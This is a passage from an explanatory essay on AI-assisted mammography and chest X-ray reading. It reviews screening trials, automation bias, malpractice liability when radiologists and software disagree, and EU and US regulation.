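| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

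Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. One radiologist with this software therefore did at least as well as two without it.

These results don't show that the software could read alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, and the radiologists in the AI group often overruled the software. They recalled 2.1% of women, although 7.2% had the top score of 10, so recalling every woman with that score would have more than tripled the number of recalls. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms were labelled extra-high risk.

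The trial also deliberately used something close to automation bias. Hernström and colleagues wanted to create a "beneficial bias", in which a low score would make radiologists less inclined to recall a healthy woman and a high score would make them less likely to overlook a cancer. This seems to have worked on average, but it could harm a woman whose cancer gets a low score. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but misleading low scores would cause this kind of loss.

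The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so those keenest to use AI couldn't choose the AI group. But they knew which group they were reading, and two of them were among the researchers. Someone who hoped the software would succeed might have looked harder when using it.

The benefit seemed to grow during the trial. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become better at using the software and come to trust it more as they saw the results of follow-up tests. That is plausible, but chance could also explain some of the change.

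### Did AI reduce interval cancers by 12%?

Many reports of the final results led with a 12% reduction in interval cancers. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* put it in the headline, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* listed it first among the findings. The figure comes from 82 cases compared with 93, a difference of 11 women out of more than 100,000.

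The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. There were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI supported mammography screening*. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

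MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, in this case 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval therefore had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. This makes it unlikely that AI raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. To show that AI lowered the rate, the whole interval would have had to be below 1.

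Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes Gommers and colleagues as acknowledging that the MASAI study "was not powered to show superiority". To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59. This 27% difference is encouraging, but the data are compatible with anything from half as many of these cancers to 8% more, and the researchers present the comparison as descriptive only.

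A screening programme has good reason to adopt the MASAI arrangement even if the 12% isn't real. The arrangement would cut its radiologists' readings by almost half and find more cancers at screening, with no sign of more interval cancers.

### AI as one of two readers

In MASAI, AI determined how many radiologists would read a mammogram. ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, tested AI as a reader. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and Lunit's software each read mammograms from 55,581 women without access to the others' findings. If any of the three readings flagged something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman.

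Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| First readers | Cases sent for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI led to the detection of 11 more cancers and slightly fewer recalls. Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, concluded in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads" in mammography screening.

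The row for AI alone is the closest any of these studies comes to Katz's proposal in New York, since radiologists would have looked only at the 5.7% of mammograms that the software flagged as suspicious. They would have found four fewer cancers and recalled about half as many women. In practice, two radiologists at the hospital read every mammogram, and they found 23 cancers that the software had not flagged.

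The discussions may also have distorted the result, because the radiologists taking part knew what each first reader had decided. In 1,898 cases, only the software flagged the mammogram. The radiologists recalled 87 of these women, or less than 5%, and 19 of the 87 had cancer. When at least one radiologist had flagged the mammogram, they recalled about 40% of the women. Dembrower and colleagues think radiologists hesitated to recall a woman whom two colleagues had considered healthy. If so, they dismissed some of the cancers that only the software had detected.

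The bias could have made 246 too low, but it could also have made it too high. For the other 227 cancers that the software flagged, at least one radiologist had been suspicious too, which probably encouraged the group to recall the woman. If AI were the only first reader, the group would have to rely on the software's suspicion and their own view of the image, and might dismiss some of those cancers.

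The radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, so automation bias can't have affected their first readings. This makes the comparison of accuracy fairer, but it leaves out a possible drawback. A radiologist who knows that the second reader is very good software might search less carefully than one who shares the work with a colleague.

ScreenTrustCAD also can't show which arrangement leads to the fewest interval cancers, because all three readers read every woman's mammograms. If a radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had missed, the woman got treatment and the cancer never became an interval cancer.

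### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

PRAIM was much larger than either Swedish study, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose Vara's software or an ordinary image viewer. A woman was counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used Vara's software.

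The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal and raised its alert when a radiologist had cleared one of the most suspicious.

Some radiologists used Vara's viewer for the mammograms tagged as normal and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the other viewers had a better zoom function. This put more of the easy cases in the AI group, so a simple comparison between the groups would be misleading. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the kinds of mammogram that a particular pair of radiologists was about as likely to read with the AI viewer as without it.

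| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in cancers and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one, so the result depends heavily on whether the adjustment is right. It accounts for who read the mammogram and whether the software tagged it as normal, but it wouldn't fully correct for any switching between viewers that happened because radiologists had noticed something suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI and, as expected, found almost no difference in cancer detection (0.8%). But the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so the check would not have revealed a moderate bias.

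The alerts provide more direct evidence because they show what a radiologist decided before and after seeing the AI's result. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

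The normal tags may also have made radiologists less careful. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36. They also read tagged mammograms quickly, in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for those without a tag or an alert. But the numbers are small and the comparison isn't adjusted for differences between the radiologists, so this is only weak evidence of automation bias.

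Vara employees were among the PRAIM researchers. The company also updated its AI models three times during the study, which is realistic but makes it harder to know which version produced the benefits.

### Later trials and national programmes

British results followed in 2026 with *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, known as the GEMINI study. Two people read every mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman whose mammogram the software had flagged as suspicious, two or three senior readers reviewed it. This design can find extra cancers but adds work, so any reduction in readings can only be estimated by calculating how other arrangements would have performed.

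Pickover (2026), in *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload*, reports that AI could raise cancer detection by 10.4% compared with human readers alone and cut workload by a third. A programme may not get both benefits in full, because a hospital that adds AI as an extra reader still keeps both human readers, while one that replaces a reader with AI loses whatever that person would have found.

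AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, is more relevant to countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists using AI found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. The review also combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into a single estimate of 13% more cancers, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more, but advises readers not to use it. That is good advice because the three studies used AI for different things.

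Some screening programmes have started using AI without waiting for more trials. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says many Swedish regions have already begun introducing AI-supported screening. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that programmes in Denmark also use AI, largely because they lack staff, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and Britain.

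### Images that no radiologist reads

PRAIM provides the largest estimate of what would happen if AI cleared mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms that the software tagged as normal. The AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found and 15% fewer recalls than the control group.

Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. Without the radiologists, those women would have been told that they were healthy. They make up 1.6% of the women whose cancers the programme found, so the loss is small compared with the gain from the alerts. The true number of cancers among the tagged mammograms must be higher, though, because the 45 include only those that radiologists noticed, and many of the radiologists had already seen the tag.

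Data from Norway suggest a similar loss with a different method of sorting the images. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports the AI scores, again from 1 to 10, of 949 cancers found by screening and 305 interval cancers.

| AI score | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 26 (2.7%) | 109 (35.7%) |
| 8 or 9 | 43 (4.5%) | 74 (24.3%) |
| 10 | 880 (92.7%) | 122 (40.0%) |

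If the programme had cleared every mammogram with a score of 7 or less, it would have missed 26 cancers that radiologists found. It would also have missed the 109 interval cancers with low scores, but two radiologists had missed those too. The software was about as good as a single radiologist. Its sensitivity was 68.3% at the first reader's specificity of 97.6%, compared with 68.6% for the first reader.

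Newer software may clear fewer of the cancers that radiologists would find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one. The share of screening-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. The update thus improved the software's detection of cancers that radiologists find, but not of those they miss.

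None of these figures comes from a programme that left mammograms unread, although Vara's certificate now allows this in Europe. Even a large trial might not detect the harm from doing so. In PRAIM, leaving the tagged mammograms unread would have missed about one cancer for every 10,000 women screened, or five in a group the size of MASAI's. MASAI's count of interval cancers was uncertain by about 26 either way. A trial of that size could rule out a large rise in missed cancers, but measuring a rise of five would take a much larger trial or years of records from many programmes.

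A screening programme that clears mammograms without a radiologist reading them also needs a way to use information that isn't in the image. In MASAI's AI group, radiologists recalled 169 of 1,110 women because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. Dembrower and colleagues say that AI-only reading shouldn't be considered unless the programme also takes account of symptoms, earlier mammograms and previous cancers. Radiologists will still need to read the images that the software can't process, which made up 0.7% of the mammograms in MASAI's AI group.

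In the EU, ChestLink is allowed to report normal chest X-rays by itself, but chest X-rays are harder to clear than mammograms because the software has to rule out every condition the image could show. If a program checked for 40 conditions, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm for each, it would clear only 67% of healthy patients.

Hospital chest X-rays are also much more likely to be abnormal than breast screening images. In this invented example, software correctly clears 60% of normal images and wrongly clears 1% of abnormal ones, both in breast screening and in a hospital where half of the chest X-rays are abnormal.

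| Out of 10,000 images | Screening mammograms | Hospital chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 57 | 5,000 |
| Correctly cleared | 5,966 | 3,000 |
| Wrongly cleared | 0.6 | 50 |
| Share of images removed from radiologists' work | 60% | 31% |
| Share of cleared images that are wrong | 1 in about 10,000 | 1 in 61 |

At the same accuracy, the software saves half as much work on chest X-rays and makes many more mistakes. Some of the 50 abnormalities would be harmless or already known to the patient's doctor, so a wrongly cleared X-ray is often less serious than a missed breast cancer. Radiologists would also miss some of the 50. Before a hospital lets software clear X-rays, it should compare the serious findings that the software and radiologists would each miss in the same patients.

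### Do the results apply elsewhere?

MASAI reduced radiologists' work mainly by removing the second reading of most mammograms. American screening usually has only one reading, so to save the same amount of work, an American hospital would have to let AI replace its only reader, which MASAI did not test.

However, AI could improve detection more in countries with single reading, because single reading misses more cancers to begin with. In a Danish screening population described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%, while two readers with arbitration had 73.9% at almost the same specificity. AI-STREAM's result is consistent with the idea that software can provide some of the benefit of a second reader.

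AI may also affect recall rates differently elsewhere. Swedish radiologists in MASAI recalled about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which AI-supported double reading of mammograms raised detection from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, but also raised recalls from 6.2% to 6.6%. That study compared these women with earlier patients, so other changes may have contributed.

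Each Swedish study used one AI product and one manufacturer's mammography machines. ScreenTrustCAD excluded women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them, and MASAI didn't record race or ethnicity. The Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), that MASAI's radiologists had moderate to high experience. Less experienced readers might gain more from the software, or they might be less able than MASAI's radiologists to dismiss its false alarms.

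The results are an even poorer guide to work outside screening. A screening mammogram is a standard image that radiologists examine for one disease, and a woman whose cancer they miss will be invited back in a year or two. A patient in an emergency department may have one of many conditions, and a missed diagnosis may not be caught in time. A hospital that wants AI to take over part of the reading of brain scans would need a trial on brain scans.

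### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Finding more cancers isn't always good for the women who have them. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and a woman who learns she has one may have surgery she didn't need. Detecting such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and nobody can tell whether it has happened to a particular patient.

MASAI's totals show why it is a concern. After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, including both screen-detected and interval cancers. A computer had assigned the women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 65 extra cases. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never.

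This also affects the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, because detecting a cancer that would never have caused symptoms counts as a success. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, with 82 still appearing between screenings, its sensitivity would have been 76.9%.

The types of cancer found give some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found at screening in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue and might never do so. None of the increase was in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, takes the large share of small invasive cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be too optimistic, because grade I cancers, the least aggressive-looking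 invasive cancers, rose from 67 to 100, and some of those may also have been harmless.

The PRAIM results are more concerning. In the adjusted results, radiologists with AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, of which in situ cancers made up 0.6, and they found fewer invasive cancers of the highest grade (0.6 per 1,000, compared with 0.8 without AI).

The next round of screening should help settle the question. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers early, women who had AI-supported screening should have fewer cancers in that round, especially large ones. In MASAI, counting both screening and interval cancers, 82 women in the AI group had a tumour that was larger than 2 cm or otherwise locally advanced, compared with 96 in the other group. This is an early hint of such an effect, though chance could explain the difference.

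None of these studies has shown that AI-supported screening prevents deaths. Deaths from breast cancer usually come years after the diagnosis, and MASAI followed women for two years after a single round of screening. Researchers use interval cancers as an early substitute for deaths because these cancers tend to be aggressive, but MASAI did not establish whether AI reduces them. The trials in Norway, Australia and Britain could provide a better answer if they follow women through several rounds and record the stage of every cancer, including those that appear after the trial's screening has ended.

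## Who is responsible when shared reading goes wrong?

A trial can show which way of dividing the reading finds more cancers, but not who should be held responsible when one is missed. Suppose a 60-year-old man has a chest X-ray, and the software flags a nodule in his left lung. The radiologist looks at the spot, decides it is a nipple shadow and reports the X-ray as normal. Fourteen months later the man coughs up blood, and the nodule proves to be cancer.

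In the reverse case, the radiologist suspects cancer, but the software rates the nodule as harmless and she follows the software. The patient suffers the same delay as when the radiologist rejects a correct warning, but here she has given up her own correct opinion.

### What each party could have known and done

When the radiologist overruled the software, she had the image and the warning in front of her. She could have compared the X-ray with an older one, asked a colleague or recommended a CT scan. Whether she should have taken any of these steps depends partly on how often the software's flags are right. If 98 of every 100 flagged nodules are harmless, she has to dismiss most of them, and even a careful radiologist will occasionally dismiss a cancer.

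When the radiologist followed the software, she already had a reason to order the CT scan. Her decision is easier to defend if the software is usually right when its reading of nodules like this one differs from hers, but she could only know that if someone had counted how often it was right in such cases.

The hospital is the obvious party to count how often its radiologists reject the AI's correct flags and accept its wrong reassurance. It also decides how many X-rays a radiologist reads per shift and whether a second radiologist looks at disagreements. If the hospital gave the radiologist 20 seconds per image and never checked the results, it contributed to the mistake in both versions.

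The manufacturer can collect reports from every hospital that uses its software, so it may know about a weakness long before any one hospital does. If it knew that the program underrates nodules near the ribs and didn't warn anyone, it bears much of the responsibility when a radiologist follows the program's wrong rating. It can also share responsibility when the software was right and the radiologist overruled it. Radiologists learn to dismiss flags from a program that marks dozens of harmless shadows for each cancer, and the manufacturer chose or recommended the cut-off for flagging.

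A patient may find it hard to prove who was at fault. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, points out that opaque software makes it difficult to establish what caused an error. Radiologists also disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

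### How mock jurors judged the radiologist

In the United States, a jury may have to decide whether a radiologist was negligent. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. They randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

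| What the mock jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and they learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein uses the term "AI penalty" for the harsher judgement that radiologists face when they miss something the AI found. He also says that when people knew the AI makes mistakes, they were more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it.

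Part of the penalty is reasonable. A radiologist who received a correct warning had one more chance to prevent the harm than a radiologist without AI. But how much the warning should have worried her depends on how often the software gives false warnings. Jurors who don't know how often that happens may treat a warning as a diagnosis.

Jurors also know the outcome when they judge a radiologist's reading. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it for themselves, they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. AI makes this worse for the radiologist. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so the patient's lawyer could show the jury that the software had already drawn a box around the tumour when the radiologist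 dismissed it.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether it matters if a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when there is bleeding, and suffered permanent brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) if she had read it both before and after. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the difference as "almost 50% more likely", though 74.7% is about 41% more than 52.9%.

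The lower figure is close to the 56% in the first experiment when nobody mentioned AI, so reading first may remove most of the penalty. The study doesn't show why. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice, or thought an opinion she formed by herself was more honest.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's advice helps protect the radiologist from blame, but it doesn't necessarily make the patient safer. Both radiologists in the story missed the bleed, and in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, reading first hardly reduced how often radiologists followed wrong advice. It could even count against the radiologist who gave up her correct suspicion of cancer, because the hospital would have a record that she had been right.

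The participants in these experiments read a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, so the percentages predict actual verdicts poorly. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, but lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to decide, so an AI penalty could affect those cases too.

### The pressure to agree with the software

Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, says in Penn State's article that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they do and are wrong, "this will be used against you". This leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

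As a rough illustration, suppose a radiologist normally orders a CT scan when she thinks the chance of cancer is above 4%. If the software flags a nodule that she dismisses and it proves to be cancer, her chance of losing a lawsuit rises from 56% to 75%. If she considered only legal risk, her cut-off would fall to 4% × 56/75, or about 3%. Among 1,000 patients with a chance between 3% and 4%, about 35 would have cancer and 965 would have a CT scan they didn't need.

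Real radiologists also think about their patients, so the shift would probably be smaller. It could also help some patients, since the man in the example might have had his CT scan in time. A hospital could reasonably decide that finding 35 cancers is worth 965 extra scans. But it should decide this by weighing the benefit to patients against the harm, and then use the same cut-off whether or not a lawsuit is likely.

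Radiologists have less legal incentive to agree with the software when it finds nothing. Mock jurors sided with the patient only slightly less often when the AI had also missed the bleed than when there was no AI, though the gap was larger when they were told the AI's error rate. A radiologist who suspects cancer can protect herself legally by ordering a CT scan, whatever the software finds. The legal pressure therefore mainly encourages radiologists to accept positive results, including false alarms.

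### Should the radiologist carry the responsibility?

The traditional view is that the radiologist makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Radiological societies in Europe and North America have said jointly that doctors should stay "in the loop", and the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization both want clinicians to be able to override AI. One reason is that patients can ask a doctor to explain a decision and hold the doctor to account, which they can't do with software.

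This view fits the first version of the case well. The radiologist looked at the nodule, judged it for herself and can say why she thought it was a nipple shadow. She is responsible for the decision even if she wasn't negligent. The view fits the reversed case less well, because she based her final decision on a rating that she couldn't examine.

It also gives her little guidance. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object that the guidelines require people to be able to overrule AI but don't specify when they should. Overruling a machine can also cause harm. In 2015 a worker at the Alton Towers theme park in England overrode a computerised safety system, and five people on a rollercoaster were seriously injured.

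Other critics think that this arrangement can make the radiologist a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers. The experiments in which radiologists repeated the software's mistakes lend this objection some support, because they suggest that a hospital can't count on a human check just because a human signs the report.

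But the strength of the objection depends on whether she could realistically have caught the error. When the software flagged the nodule, she only had to look at one spot, so it would be odd to say she had no control. When it wrongly reassured her, she had at least noticed the nodule. The objection would be strongest if the software had marked nothing and she had overlooked the nodule too. A hospital that bought the software to save time might not have given her enough time to catch that mistake.

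Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, has proposed making institutions justify and evaluate their use of AI instead of relying on individuals to oversee it. A hospital that followed his advice would have to show that its radiologists catch enough of the software's mistakes at their normal working speed. If it couldn't, it would share the blame for the missed nodule. This wouldn't excuse a radiologist who dismissed a clear warning without looking, but it would give the hospital a reason to find out whether their checks work before a patient is harmed.

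### AI as a second opinion

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a compromise. The doctor makes her own diagnosis, and the AI then gives a second opinion. If the two agree, nothing more needs to happen. If the AI contradicts her, another doctor has to give an opinion. Kempt and Nagel call this the rule of disagreement.

They argue that when two doctors disagree, each can give reasons, challenge the other's and change her mind. A doctor can't settle a disagreement with software this way, because it doesn't respond to her reasons and, they think, can't offer proper reasons of its own. She must either justify rejecting a result she can't question or accept one she can't confirm. Bringing in another doctor restores the exchange of reasons and leaves humans responsible for the diagnosis.

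Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a doctor but dies before she can discuss the case with him. They say that she couldn't simply adopt his diagnosis, since he could no longer take responsibility for it. The comparison is less convincing if acting on his opinion only means ordering another test. If he had left a note saying "possible cancer, do a CT", most doctors would probably think it responsible to order one.

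The rule would have helped in both versions of the nodule case. The radiologist and the software disagreed each time, so another radiologist would have looked at the X-ray before the man went home. The extra work might be manageable. If the software flags 10% of X-rays and radiologists reject nine out of ten flags, 9% of X-rays would need another reading because of rejected flags, far fewer than with routine double reading.

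It is less certain that the other radiologist would have caught the cancer. Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD seemed reluctant to side with the software against their colleagues, so a department that adopts the rule should let the other radiologist read the X-ray without knowing which judgment came from the software and which from a colleague.

The rule also works only if the first radiologist makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a blog post about their paper, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that doctors may be tempted to get the AI's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. They also make an exception for places without doctors, where a diagnosis from AI may be better than none.

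Pozzi and colleagues raise two further problems with consulting another doctor. A patient with a blood clot in the lung may not have time to wait for one, though a nodule can usually wait a day. The other doctor may also give a third, different opinion, which would leave the case undecided.

The most serious objection to Kempt and Nagel's rule is that a doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong, which one group of researchers calls "false confirmation". If the software and the radiologist both overlook a nodule, the rule doesn't help the patient, and the agreement may make the radiologist more confident in the wrong answer. Jongsma and Sand argue in their reply, *Agree to disagree*, that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, so a doctor should have to justify her diagnosis whether or not the AI agrees. To find shared mistakes, a hospital would need to have some of the agreed cases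 reread.

Pozzi and colleagues argue against a standard procedure for every disagreement, because a disagreement can reveal real uncertainty and point to a better option than either side first suggested. For the nodule, a follow-up scan in three months might be a sensible compromise between a biopsy and no action. This is good advice for a doctor with time to think, but a department that reads hundreds of X-rays a day needs a default. Kempt and Nagel's rule is a reasonable default if radiologists may depart from it in an emergency.

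### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Under *Article 14* (European Commission, consolidated text as of 27 July 2026), providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

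These duties don't yet apply to radiology software. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed many of the Act's deadlines. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The device industry lobbied for an exemption and didn't get one, but the Commission can limit requirements that duplicate medical device law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical devices and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent. Article 14 may therefore never apply to them in full.

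The AI Act may not do much for a radiologist who followed the software's wrong rating. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that providers have to make users aware of automation bias, while hospitals only have to assign oversight to competent people. But working conditions also cause automation bias, and providers don't control those. A provider could perhaps comply by putting a warning in the manual and training materials. The warning might not change how the radiologist reads scans, but it could make her look more culpable after a mistake, because she had been told about the danger.

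Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the rule to be hard to enforce, because someone would have to prove that automation bias had occurred. A record of the radiologist's unaided first reading would be useful evidence.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy. It does not require a person to look at every image, so a hospital might provide this oversight by monitoring results. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

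In the United States, the FDA regulates software according to its intended use. Its regulation for programs that mark findings such as lung nodules on X-rays describes them as aids not intended to replace a qualified radiologist's review. The radiologist in the example therefore had to read the whole X-ray whatever the software marked. The agency can also authorise software that works without a specialist, as it did in 2018 for a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The maker of an autonomous X-ray reader would have to show that it is safe without a radiologist to catch its mistakes, which is harder than showing that radiologists do well with its help.

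Other American rules assume that a physician reads the image. Federal standards require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, so changing New York's rules, as Katz wants, would not be enough alone. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays for interpreting a scan as a physician's service. A hospital that replaced the physician could lose that payment and save less.

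English law has no special rule for AI. A court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the radiologist did, and whether those doctors' view stands up to logical scrutiny. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a better statistical record alone doesn't create a duty to use AI. It would give weight to whether the doctor's institution had endorsed the software and whether the software was transparent enough, and it stresses keeping good records. On this approach, a radiologist who wrote down why she thought the nodule was a nipple shadow would be in a much better position than one who dismissed the flag with a click.

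### What patients want to know

In *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, an interview study about software that helps decide who needs an implanted defibrillator, some patients thought AI could provide a second opinion, and others strongly disagreed. One man said that a second opinion has to come from another doctor or scientist, and that the software's output is just data, like a heart monitor reading or a blood test. Several patients said they would be more understanding of a doctor's mistake than of the software's. The staff of the Copenhagen radiology department had a similar double standard for errors. The interviews show the range of patients' views but not how common each one is, and heart patients may think differently from people who have a chest X-ray.

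Pozzi and colleagues also cite a survey as a sign that patients may accept AI more readily if a human can overrule it. If so, patients should know when no human will check its reading. If only software will read a woman's mammogram, the screening programme could tell her so in her invitation and let her ask for a radiologist. Without that option, her consent would mean little, because her only alternative would be to skip screening.

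A Texas law passed in 2025 allows doctors to use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell their patients that they use it. Knowing that the hospital used AI would have done little for the man with the nodule, but he might have asked for a CT scan if he had known that the software and his radiologist disagreed.

Most shadows flagged by the software are harmless, so telling patients about every flag a radiologist dismisses would frighten many of them needlessly. A hospital could instead tell patients when the radiologist is unsure, or when a second radiologist agrees with the software. A patient could then weigh the small chance of cancer against the radiation and worry of another scan. If he declined the scan, he would share responsibility for that choice, but not for a weakness in the software that the manufacturer knew about but did not disclose.
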